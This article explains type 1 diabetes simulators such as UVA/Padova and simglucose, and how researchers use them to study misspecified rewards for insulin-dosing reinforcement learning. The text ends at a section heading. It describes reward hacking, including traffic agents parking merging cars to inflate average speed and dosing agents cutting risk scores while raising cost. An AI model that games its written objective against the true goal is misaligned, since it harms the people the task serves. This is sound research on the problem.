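# Type 1 diabetes simulators as tests of misspecified rewards for insulin dosing

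## Insulin dosing and the need for a written reward

A type 1 diabetes simulator is a computer model of how a person's blood glucose responds to food and insulin. Engineers use these simulators to test insulin-dosing software before any patient wears it. Since 2022, researchers have also used them in machine learning to study what happens when a program learns to dose insulin by pursuing one written goal and the experimenter then judges it by another. A program can't directly pursue the goal of keeping a person well, so someone has to write down a number for it to maximize, and that number may be a poor measure of the person's health.

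### The disease and the devices

Insulin is a hormone that helps glucose pass from the blood into cells. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, so most people with the disease must take it every day to stay alive. *Type 1 Diabetes*, a guide from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), reports that about 1.7 million American adults and 304,000 Americans under 20 had the disease in 2021.

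Too much insulin harms a person within hours. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work 10 to 15 minutes after it goes under the skin and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. No pump can take a dose back out. Hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, begins below 70 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood) and may make a person shaky, hungry or confused. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets a second threshold at 54 mg/dL, the level at which the brain starts to run short of glucose and the person needs immediate treatment. A severe episode can lead to seizure, coma or death.

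Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and most of this damage builds up over years. The best evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomly assigned people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months, averaged about 7% in the intensive group and about 9% in the standard group. These values correspond to mean glucose of roughly 154 and 212 mg/dL. The rates at which eye, kidney and nerve complications appeared and worsened were 50 to 76% lower with intensive treatment. A severe shortage of insulin can also cause harm quickly, because the body burns fat instead of glucose, and the acids this releases can build up into ketoacidosis, a medical emergency.

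Two devices make automatic dosing possible. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that reports glucose every few minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood, so its readings are noisy and lag behind blood glucose, most noticeably after meals. An insulin pump delivers a small, steady background dose, called the basal dose, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct a high reading. A closed-loop controller is the algorithm that uses the CGM readings to set the pump's doses. Together, the three form an artificial pancreas.

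The products on sale are not fully automatic. In *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026) found that every current system but one still needs the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Most of the systems' algorithms belong to two families. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the accumulated past gap, and how fast glucose is changing. Model-predictive control (MPC) forecasts glucose with a mathematical model of the patient and picks the doses whose forecast gives the lowest value of a written cost function.

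### Dosing as a reinforcement-learning task

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-built rule with trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied this method to insulin dosing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, and later work on misspecified rewards adopted their setup.

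Every five minutes, the agent observes the previous four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. It isn't told about meals, so it has to infer them from rising glucose. It also doesn't see the simulator's internal state, which consists of 13 quantities that change at each step as the body absorbs food and insulin. The simulator also has physiological parameters that stay fixed during a run and make it behave like a particular person. One set of these parameters is called a virtual patient. At each step, the agent chooses the insulin dose for the next five minutes, which may be zero. The simulator then advances the virtual patient by five minutes and returns a new observation and a reward.

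A policy is a rule that maps observations to doses, and it need not be learned. As a baseline, Fox and colleagues wrote a policy that imitates a careful person dosing by hand. It gives the basal dose throughout. At a meal, it adds the grams of carbohydrate divided by the patient's carbohydrate ratio. If the patient has not eaten in the past three hours, it also adds the excess of glucose over target divided by a correction factor. For example, if one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the target is 120 mg/dL, a 60-gram meal eaten at a glucose of 200 mg/dL requires 6 units for the food and 2 for the correction. The learned policy uses a neural network, with weights adjusted by training, instead of this formula.

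Training adjusts them to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Fox and colleagues chose 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead keeps 89% of its weight, a reward four hours ahead 62%, and a reward a day ahead about 5.5%. That suits insulin, whose main effects arrive within hours, but it gives nerve damage ten years away practically no weight. The slow harm of high glucose can influence the agent only if the designer penalizes high glucose in the reward at each five-minute step. The designer must judge how large that penalty should be, because the algorithm does not determine it.

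### Why "keep glucose healthy" is not yet a reward

Time in range, a standard clinical measure, is the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It cannot distinguish between two controllers that produce identical days except for one hour, which the patient spends at 60 mg/dL under controller A and at 250 mg/dL under controller B. Under both, the patient is out of range for one hour in 24.

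Fox and colleagues used a glycemic risk index, a formula that turns a glucose reading into a risk score, with constants from Magni and co-workers. Those constants give 70 and 280 mg/dL the same risk, and risk rises toward either extreme, so a reading of 60 scores roughly twice as bad as 250. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) builds its reward on an older index of the same form, named after Boris Kovatchev. With Kovatchev's constants, 250 scores about two-thirds worse than 60. Whether Controller A wins therefore depends on which index is used.

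Cruder rewards weigh low and high glucose differently. In *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026), the reward subtracts 3 for each unit of time below 70 mg/dL, 1 for time between 180 and 250, and 2 for time above 250. An hour at 60 is therefore penalized three times as much as an hour at 250, but only one and a half times as much as an hour at 251. The penalty is the same at 40 as at 60, although doctors consider 40 much more dangerous.

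Clinical guidance only partly determines what the reward should be. The American Diabetes Association recommends that most adults spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL but tolerates up to a quarter of the time above 180, so it clearly considers lows more urgent. But these targets apply to a whole glucose record and don't specify how many minutes at 250 a patient should accept to avoid one minute at 60. An agent that maximizes a sum of rewards needs that exchange rate.

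The designer must also decide whether the reward should depend on anything besides the glucose level. Bringing controller B's patient down from 250 mg/dL takes extra insulin, which costs money, and the reward may or may not include that expense. A designer may also care how fast glucose is changing. The risk cost in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depends on the rate of change as well as the level, so two patients at 80 mg/dL can score differently if one patient's glucose is dropping fast. *GUIDE* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the daily actions of people with type 1 diabetes, adds separate terms for meals, insulin, sleep, stability and the repetition of actions. The designer also has to choose a weight for each added term.

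### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Many rewards are defensible, so the one a designer writes down will seldom be exactly the one that matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies this gap experimentally. The agent trains on a proxy reward. The experimenter treats a second reward, called the true reward, as the real goal and uses it only for scoring. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gains proxy reward while true reward falls.

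Their clearest case comes from a traffic simulation. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway with little disturbance to traffic, but agents with larger networks parked the merging cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because nobody on the highway had to slow down, but it made the average commute longer because the parked cars never arrived.

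Pan and colleagues sort such mismatches into three types by the error in the written reward. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly, as when a glucose reward penalizes low glucose too little. A proxy has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the domain, such as glucose at night. A mismatch is ontological if the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the goal, as when speed stands in for commuting time. They put their own glucose experiment in this last class because the proxy was a glycemic risk score, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Agents with larger networks lowered the risk of hypoglycemia but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more.

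The "true" reward is only the one the experiment uses to score the agent. Pan and colleagues justify using cost for this by pointing to patients who cannot easily afford insulin and may want the cheapest plan rather than the safest. Many doctors would call the risk score the real goal and cost a distraction, and later experiments do train on cost and score on risk. Either arrangement provides evidence about what happens when an agent is trained on one reward and scored on another. Whether the agent's behavior is bad for a patient is a separate question that depends on which reward one would defend.

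A fall in the true reward must also be measured against a baseline. Pan and colleagues compare larger networks with smaller ones. Other experimenters compare the agent with a base policy, which is an acceptable existing controller. The two comparisons can give different results, because an agent might score lower on the true reward than a smaller network and still beat the controller a patient uses today.

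Pan and colleagues tried checking beforehand that the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together, but this gave little protection against reward hacking. In most of their cases, the two rewards had a strong positive correlation and reward hacking appeared anyway.

### Why experimenters use a simulator

This experiment would be nearly impossible in a clinic, because sensor readings are late and noisy, emergency visits are rare, and eye damage takes years to show. A simulator has the virtual patient's exact glucose and a complete record of the insulin, so the experimenter can compute both rewards at every step.

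Trial and error also needs a great many trials, and some of the errors are terrible. Fox and colleagues trained each agent from scratch for 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, which comes to more than 16 years with a single virtual patient. When they tested whatever policy the training happened to end on, almost half of the ten-day test runs reached a glucose below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is highly unlikely. Choosing more carefully among the policies saved along the way brought that down to 0.07%. (The virtual patients never eat something sweet when they feel low, as real people do, so these figures overstate the danger.)

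Another reason to use simulated patients is that they allow tests long enough to find rare failures. Fox and colleagues tested a version of the agent that started from a network trained on another patient. They found no catastrophic failures in more than 12 years of simulated testing, but found 20 in the full test of about 90,000 days.

The experimenter fixes a proxy reward and a true reward, trains an agent on the proxy alone, then runs the finished policy on meals and sensor noise that it did not meet in training and records both rewards. The experimenter then repeats this with a more capable agent. Pan and colleagues increased capability mainly by enlarging the network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand across their environments. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score improves from one agent to the next while the true score gets worse.

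Most of the difficulty lies in the choices made before the first run. The experimenter picks a simulator and then a risk index, which fixes how a glucose level of 60 mg/dL compares with one of 250. The experimenter then turns the index into a training reward, with a rule for runs that must stop because glucose falls too low. Anyone who uses MPC instead of a learning agent writes a cost function instead. Whether the chosen score tracks outcomes in real patients is worth asking at this point, because the answer bears on which reward should be called true. The experimenter then decides whether risk will be the proxy for cost or cost the proxy for risk. Testing also requires virtual patients the agent has not trained on, and some way to tell whether a high score comes from good dosing or from an error in the simulator.

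## Choosing a simulator: UVA/Padova and simglucose

Fox et al. and Pan et al. both ran their glucose experiments on the UVA/Padova simulator, a model from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it for a narrow purpose in 2008, and papers often cite the acceptance to defend using the simulator. The acceptance does not cover simglucose, a free Python copy that machine-learning researchers commonly use.

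### From a meal to a sensor reading

The model describes the body with 13 numbers, which *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) lists for simglucose. Three are amounts of food: solid in the stomach, liquid in the stomach, and food in the gut. Three are amounts of glucose: in the blood plasma, in the tissues, and in the fluid under the skin, where the sensor sits. Four are amounts of insulin: two in successive pools under the skin, one in the liver, and one in the plasma. The last three are delayed signals for how strongly insulin is acting, one for muscle and fat and two for the liver.

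*Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) writes the model as one function. Its inputs are the 13 numbers, the insulin and carbohydrate now arriving, and 29 parameters that describe the patient. It outputs each of the 13 numbers' rate of change. The program uses these rates to update the numbers over a small time step, then repeats the calculation.

A meal starts in the stomach, which grinds solid food ($Q_1$) into liquid ($Q_2$) and passes the liquid to the gut ($Q_{gut}$):

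$$\dot Q_1 = D(t) - k_{gri}Q_1$$
$$\dot Q_2 = k_{gri}Q_1 - k_{empt}Q_2$$
$$\dot Q_{gut} = k_{empt}Q_2 - k_{abs}Q_{gut}$$

A dot marks a rate of change, $D(t)$ is the carbohydrate the patient is eating, and each $k$ is the fraction that moves on per minute. The emptying rate $k_{empt}$ varies with how full the stomach is. It is high just after a meal, drops as the stomach empties, and rises again near the end, so carbohydrate from a large meal doesn't reach the blood at a steady rate. Glucose appears in the plasma at the rate $R_a = f\,k_{abs}Q_{gut}/BW$, where $f$ is the fraction of absorbed carbohydrate that reaches the blood and $BW$ is body weight.

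Plasma glucose ($G_p$) and tissue glucose ($G_t$) follow two balance equations:

$$\dot G_p = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1G_p + k_2G_t$$
$$\dot G_t = k_1G_p - k_2G_t - U_{id}$$

$EGP$ is the glucose that the liver adds, which is why a patient who hasn't eaten all night can still wake up with high glucose. $U_{ii}$ is the constant amount that the brain and red blood cells use without insulin. $E$ is the amount that the kidneys excrete in urine once glucose passes a threshold. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ move glucose between plasma and tissue, and $U_{id}$ is the insulin-dependent uptake by muscle and fat. Dividing $G_p$ by a volume gives the concentration $G$ in mg/dL.

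Insulin from the pump ($u$) has to get out of the skin first. It enters one pool, where the molecules are still clumped together, and some of it moves to a second pool as they separate:

$$\dot I_{sc1} = u - (k_d + k_{a1})I_{sc1}$$
$$\dot I_{sc2} = k_dI_{sc1} - k_{a2}I_{sc2}$$

Both pools drain into the plasma, at the combined rate $k_{a1}I_{sc1} + k_{a2}I_{sc2}$. Plasma insulin exchanges with insulin in the liver, and the body clears some from each. What remains lowers glucose in two ways, by restraining the liver and by letting muscle and fat take glucose up:

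$$EGP = k_{p1} - k_{p2}G_p - k_{p3}X^L$$
$$U_{id} = \frac{(V_{m0} + V_{mx}X)\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

Neither formula contains the insulin now in the blood, $I$. They use the delayed signals instead, $X^L$ for the liver and $X$ for muscle and fat. The second one follows

$$\dot X = -p_{2U}\,[X - (I - I_b)]$$

where $I_b$ is the patient's basal insulin level. At each moment $X$ moves toward the current excess of insulin over that level, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. The liver's signal goes through two such steps in a row.

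A simulated pump failure shows how long insulin takes to lower glucose. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) simulated a pump stuck at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour, starting with the patient steady at 110 mg/dL. Even a virtual patient at the 99th percentile of insulin sensitivity took 27.5 minutes to fall to 90 mg/dL. By then the pump had delivered nearly 69 units, compared with the 47 that the average virtual adult uses in a day. The next 20 mg/dL fall took only ten minutes. A learning agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the doses that cause a fall in glucose come long before it, and some of the insulin already delivered has yet to act when the fall appears.

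The sensor adds a delay of its own. Glucose under the skin, $G_s$, trails blood glucose according to

$$\dot G_s = (G - G_s)/T_s$$

If $T_s$ is ten minutes and blood glucose is falling steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, the reading settles 20 mg/dL too high, so a patient at 65 appears to be at 85. The simulator then adds a calibration error and random noise. The noise is correlated, so a reading that is too high tends to be followed by another, and an agent can't remove the noise by averaging a few readings. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors of one brand. About 69% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dL.

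### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto et al., 2014) gives the scope as "certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms". In April 2008 the agency granted a closed-loop study an investigational device exemption, which permits a trial of an unapproved device in people. The study's only preclinical evidence came from the simulator.

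The accepted system had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), error models for three glucose sensors and delivery models for two pumps. The University of Virginia's *Commercially Available U.Va. Diabetes Simulator Accelerating the Pace of Research and Development* (2011) credits the model to data from 300 people with type 1 diabetes, but a 2016 doctoral thesis by Visentin reports that the Padova group fitted the underlying model to 204 healthy people. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, reliable statistics on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The designers kept that pattern of variation and shifted the averages. They raised the liver's glucose output for type 1 diabetes, then made children more sensitive to insulin than adults and adolescents less sensitive.

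Kovatchev and colleagues checked that UVA/Padova's virtual patients reproduced the range of correction factors seen in real children and adults, the glucose traces of children in a clinical trial, and moderate episodes of low blood glucose that doctors had induced in adults. For ruling out a dangerous controller before a supervised trial, a broad and roughly realistic virtual population may well be more useful than a handful of animals.

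Regulatory acceptance of the simulator doesn't cover any reward function, even one based on the simulator's own indices. The 2008 software reports mean glucose, time in several ranges, and separate indices for low and high readings, and leaves the user to decide what matters.

The acceptance also does not cover any controller, learned or otherwise. The April exemption was a separate decision about one algorithm, and a new algorithm needs its own. Kovatchev and colleagues say that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They also call it premature to claim an FDA approval label for the simulator, and prefer "acceptance for certain types of preclinical experiments".

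A limit that matters more for reinforcement learning is that the FDA accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only, according to Dalla Man and colleagues. Users can simulate several meals, but the patient's parameters stay fixed throughout the day, and the developers warn that the results would not be realistic. Fox and colleagues trained on 20-day runs and tested on ten-day runs. The FDA's decision therefore doesn't support claims about how a real patient would fare over ten days. The simulator can still be used for experiments on misspecified rewards, which need a simulated patient that responds plausibly to insulin and two rewards that can diverge.

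### The 2008, 2013 and 2018 versions

The 2008 version contains the equations above. Its main weakness was that it described the body's response at low glucose poorly, and the 2013 revision focused on improving this.

Dalla Man and colleagues made two changes to the physiology. The first was to let insulin act more strongly as glucose falls below the patient's basal level, an effect that earlier experiments had found in people with type 1 diabetes:

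$$U_{id} = \frac{[V_{m0} + V_{mx}X(1 + r_1\,risk)]\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

The term $risk$ is zero at or above the basal glucose level, grows as glucose falls below it, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. Its shape comes from Kovatchev's glycemic risk index, which other researchers use to score controllers. An experimenter who scores the 2013 version with Kovatchev risk should keep in mind that the formula is also part of the simulated body.

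The second change added glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose when levels run low. Glucagon counteracts the first change by helping to raise the patient's glucose. The group had reason to include both changes. They had fitted a simpler model with the stronger insulin effect to data from 32 adults, using readings down to 60 mg/dL. Below 60 mg/dL, the model predicted lower glucose than the adults had, which the group attributed to its lack of a hormonal response to low glucose.

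The 2013 version also has new virtual patients. Average fasting glucose in adults fell from 143 to 120 mg/dL, close to the target in the group's own closed-loop trials. New rules for setting the carbohydrate ratio, which imitate how doctors find it, raised the adult average from 10.5 to 15.9 grams per unit. At those averages, the dose for 60 grams of carbohydrate is 5.7 units in the 2008 version and 3.8 in the 2013 version. Using a dosing rule from the 2008 version in the 2013 version without adjusting it could therefore give a patient 50% too much insulin.

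Neither version has a time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, notes that the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, fixed this by letting insulin sensitivity vary over the day, in a pattern that differs between patients. They added the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose toward morning, along with models of newer fast-acting insulins, inhaled insulin and newer sensors. They describe the result as valid for a single day, which is still well short of ten. (Some papers call this version S2017.)

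For most reward experiments, it is tolerable that the simulated physiology doesn't change with the time of day. It is a real limitation when testing a proxy with the wrong scope, in Pan and colleagues' sense, such as a reward that counts glucose only at night. Differences between night and day physiology are one of the main reasons why good glucose control at night might not lead to good control during the day, and the simulator leaves them out.

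### Simglucose

*Simglucose* (Xie, 2018) reimplements the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator in Python for reinforcement learning. It has 30 virtual patients (10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults) instead of 300. The user picks a patient, a sensor and a pump by name, then writes a meal schedule or has the program generate random meals. One of Xie's example schedules has 45 grams of carbohydrate at 7:00, 70 at noon, 15 at 16:00, 80 at 18:00 and 10 at 23:00. A fixed random seed makes a run repeatable, so the user can test two controllers on the same meals and sensor noise.

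The software follows Gym, a standard interface between learning agents and their environments, and since 2023 it has also followed Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Each step returns the observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a record of extra information. Through these interfaces, the action is a single number, the basal rate, so the agent can't deliver a separate bolus and has to cover a meal by raising the basal rate for a while. Controllers written outside Gym can set both the basal rate and the bolus.

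The interface's default reward is the drop in a glycemic risk index from one step to the next. Users can replace it, but only with a function of the past hour's glucose readings, so a reward that penalizes insulin use requires changing the environment itself. Since September 2018, the extra information has included the patient's complete internal state, which is convenient for computing a true reward from exact glucose. But if that state leaks into the agent's observation, the agent can tell how much food is in the stomach, and its results no longer apply to any device a person could wear.

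Published experiments end episodes at different glucose limits. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) reports that the original code stopped below 70 or above 350 mg/dL, and lowers the upper limit to 200 for its own tests. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) stops only below 10 or above 600. A floor of 70 ends the run at a mild low that a patient would treat with juice, so the agent gets no experience of recovering from one. If the floor is 10, the agent can keep collecting rewards for hours at levels that would kill a person. Because the limits vary this much, it is safest to read them in the environment file of the installed copy and publish them with the results.

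### Why "FDA-approved simglucose" is wrong

Xie calls simglucose an implementation of the "FDA-approved" UVA/Padova simulator, and other papers have shortened this description so that simglucose itself seems to be approved. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) goes further and presents simglucose as a joint product of the Universities of Virginia and Padova that can replace preclinical trials.

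The FDA accepted the original UVA/Padova simulator for a type of preclinical test but did not approve it as a product. That acceptance applies to the Virginia and Padova group's own software, so simglucose is neither FDA-approved nor FDA-accepted. In the limitations section of *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that simglucose is an open-source implementation built on equations published in 2007, while the FDA-accepted simulator is a proprietary, commercial program. They add that simglucose leaves out influences such as illness and hydration.

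The distinction matters because a copy can differ from the original in ways that change the results. In the published equations, for example, a whole meal enters the stomach at one instant, while *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* describes simglucose meals that enter at 5 grams a minute. This difference is probably harmless, and arguably an improvement, but a regulator who had reviewed one program would have no grounds for vouching for the other.

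Screven and colleagues also show that simglucose is useful for comparing algorithms. They had translated the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source insulin delivery system, from one programming language to another, and used simglucose to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. They ran both versions on all 30 simulated patients with the same meals and sensor noise, and each averaged 84.9% time in range. Errors in the simulated body affect both results, so the comparison is easier to trust than either number alone, and most reward-hacking results are comparisons of this kind.

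Simglucose's default therapy settings gave several virtual patients too much insulin, so the team had to reduce the doses before the comparison. Even then, two of the children had glucose below 70 mg/dL more than 4% of the time. A base policy built from the default settings may therefore be poor, and beating it would be little evidence that a learned agent doses well.

### How the reward-hacking experiments inherited the code

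Fox and colleagues built their environment on simglucose, and their research group, MLD3, released the code as *RL4BG*. It keeps simglucose's physiology but changes the task. RL4BG replaces simglucose's observation, the latest sensor reading, with the last four hours of readings and doses. It also fits the range of possible doses to each patient, since an ordinary dose for a large adult could be dangerous for a small child.

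The project needed a free simulator that could run unattended, because it drew on more than 2.1 million hours (about 240 years) of simulated data. Pan and colleagues then used this environment for their glucose experiment, and later reward-hacking papers started from the same code.

The shared origin makes results easier to compare, because a difference between two papers is less likely to come from a difference between their simulated patients. It also limits what agreement between papers can prove. If several papers find that agents on this code use more insulin as they lower glucose risk, they have confirmed this only in one model of diabetes, which has 30 patients and doesn't represent time of day.

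### The choices open now

For an experiment about rewards, simglucose or its descendant RL4BG is still the sensible starting point. Both are free, all their equations can be inspected, and there are published results to compare with. The alternatives are worth the extra effort when the experiment needs something simglucose lacks.

The licensed UVA/Padova simulator is the right choice for a company preparing a submission to the FDA, because it is the one with regulatory standing. The University of Virginia licensed it exclusively to The Epsilon Group, a medical research firm, in 2011. The simulator is less convenient for machine learning because it confines algorithms to a block inside Simulink, an engineering program. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* chose the open-source version for this reason. Buyers should also check which version they are getting. The latest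 commercial release in 2022, which *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used, had 33 patients and no daily variation in insulin sensitivity.

Another proprietary simulator, DMMS.R, includes type 2 diabetes. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to simulate 101 adults with each type of diabetes for 90 days. The virtual patients misjudged the carbohydrates in their meals and took a 20-gram glucose tablet whenever their glucose fell below 30 mg/dL. A rescue rule like this is a simple way to avoid the unrealistic deaths of patients who never eat when they feel low, but it also hides some of the harm a bad policy does.

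GluCoEnv is the option for speed because it runs the 2008 model, with the same mix of 30 patients, on graphics processors. This helps when an experiment needs many agents of different sizes. Its *Reward Function* documentation gives a blood glucose risk index as the basis of the reward but marks the explanation as still to be written, so anyone using GluCoEnv for a reward experiment should read the reward in the code or write their own.

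Simulators built on Roman Hovorka's model of glucose and insulin are useful mainly because they represent the body with different equations from UVA/Padova's. If a reward-hacking result appears with both sets of equations, it is much less likely to be a quirk of one of them. The Cambridge version has 18 virtual patients. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) reports that it has far fewer states and parameters than UVA/Padova and includes variation over the day, but the FDA has not accepted it. A version from Oregon Health & Science University adds exercise, which the UVA/Padova simulator omits. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* tested a controller on that version's 99 virtual patients, which the simulator's developers had generated from the data of 20 real patients.

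*DiabAgent* (2026) introduces DiabetSim, which uses another set of equations and includes physical activity, illness and day-to-day changes in insulin sensitivity. DiabetSim sets the prescribed treatment separately from the patient's physiology, so an experimenter can study the effects of a wrong prescription. But its patients vary less than those in simglucose, because it has only eight physiological types.

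The unified simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 with or without one. The basal rate is fixed, the agent recommends boluses and meals, and a patient model determines whether the advice is followed. This suits research on decision support, but a misspecified reward could cause harm in a new way, by leading the agent to recommend food to make up for too much insulin. Because the agent also recommends meals, the results aren't directly comparable with those from RL4BG, where the agent controls only insulin.

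## Choosing a glucose risk index

Experimenters usually choose between two glycemic risk indices, Kovatchev risk and Magni risk, whose formulas differ only in three constants. That difference shifts the lowest-risk glucose level by about 27 mg/dL and reverses the ranking of some glucose records.

### Kovatchev risk

The glucose scale is lopsided. As a talk in *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* points out, a reading of 300 mg/dL is 200 above a target of 100, while a reading of 50 is only 50 below it. A score based on distance from the target would rate the high reading as four times as bad, even though the low reading is the emergency.

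In 1997 Kovatchev and co-workers proposed a remedy, which stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end before any scoring happens. It replaces a reading of $b$ mg/dL with

$$f(b) = \gamma\,[(\ln b)^{\alpha} - \beta]$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Three requirements fix the three constants. The whole range of readings, 20 to 600 mg/dL, should become symmetric around zero, so $f(600) = -f(20)$. The target range should too, so $f(180) = -f(70)$. The two extremes should land on $\pm\sqrt{10}$, so that squaring and multiplying by ten gives a maximum risk of 100.

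The first two requirements mean that $\beta$ lies halfway between the transformed ends of both ranges:

$$\beta = \frac{(\ln 20)^{\alpha} + (\ln 600)^{\alpha}}{2} = \frac{(\ln 70)^{\alpha} + (\ln 180)^{\alpha}}{2}$$

An ordinary logarithm ($\alpha = 1$) nearly works, since it puts the middle of the first range at 110 mg/dL and the middle of the second at 112. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.084 closes the gap. The two sums are then 3.285 + 7.476 and 4.797 + 5.964, both 10.761, and half of that is 5.381 after rounding. The third requirement gives $\gamma = \sqrt{10}/(7.476 - 5.381) = 1.509$. The risk is ten times the square:

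$$r_K(b) = 10\,\big(1.509\,[(\ln b)^{1.084} - 5.381]\big)^2$$

For someone with diabetes, the glucose risk index is zero at 112.5 mg/dL. Kovatchev's review *Diabetes Technology* cautions that this is higher than a healthy person's fasting level, which would be under 100 mg/dL.

### The low and high blood glucose indices

Kovatchev risk scores one reading. To summarize a record of $n$ readings, researchers average the two sides of the curve separately. Let $r_{low}(b)$ equal $r_K(b)$ below 112.5 mg/dL and zero otherwise, and let $r_{high}(b)$ equal $r_K(b)$ above 112.5 and zero otherwise. The low and high blood glucose indices (LBGI and HBGI) are then

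$$LBGI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{low}(b_i) \qquad HBGI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{high}(b_i)$$

Both averages run over all $n$ readings, including those that contribute zero. Adding the two indices gives the average risk of the whole record.

The split is worth reporting because nearly equal totals can hide different dangers. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* compared learned agents with a fixed dosing rule on one simulated patient. Total risk was 5.50 under the rule and 5.48 under the agent trained on Kovatchev risk. But LBGI was 1.13 under the agent and 0.87 under the rule, and the patient spent 3.75% of the time below 72 mg/dL under the agent, compared with 2.42% under the rule.

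Neither index separates severity from frequency. One hour at 50 mg/dL in an otherwise perfect day gives an LBGI of 0.94, and so do about 2.9 hours at 70 mg/dL. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* also notes that a high LBGI may come from many mild lows, a few serious ones, or a mixture.

In real patients, the LBGI typically accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in significant hypoglycemia over the following three to six months, according to *Diabetes Technology*. This supports using the low half of the curve as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how to weigh lows against highs.

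### Magni risk

Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, kept Kovatchev's form and changed the constants, in their words "to better suit control performance results". Their paper gives conditions instead of numbers. Readings of 70 and 280 mg/dL must both score 25, and 50 must score the same as 400. The version that spread through reinforcement learning has these constants:

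$$r_M(b) = 10\,\big(3.35506\,[(\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932]\big)^2$$

The two formulas give the following scores.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 112.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 22.3 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

With Kovatchev's constants, risk is about the same at 70 mg/dL as at 180, and about the same at 50 as at 250. Magni risk is zero near 139 mg/dL. The target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and Magni risk at 180 is 3.1, a seventh of its value at 70.

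Magni and colleagues used their index only to score finished runs. In their first experiment, the controller's target was 112 mg/dL, almost exactly the level at which Kovatchev's risk function is zero. Once Fox and colleagues trained on the index, an agent would seek the glucose level with the lowest risk score.

### What the choice does to an agent

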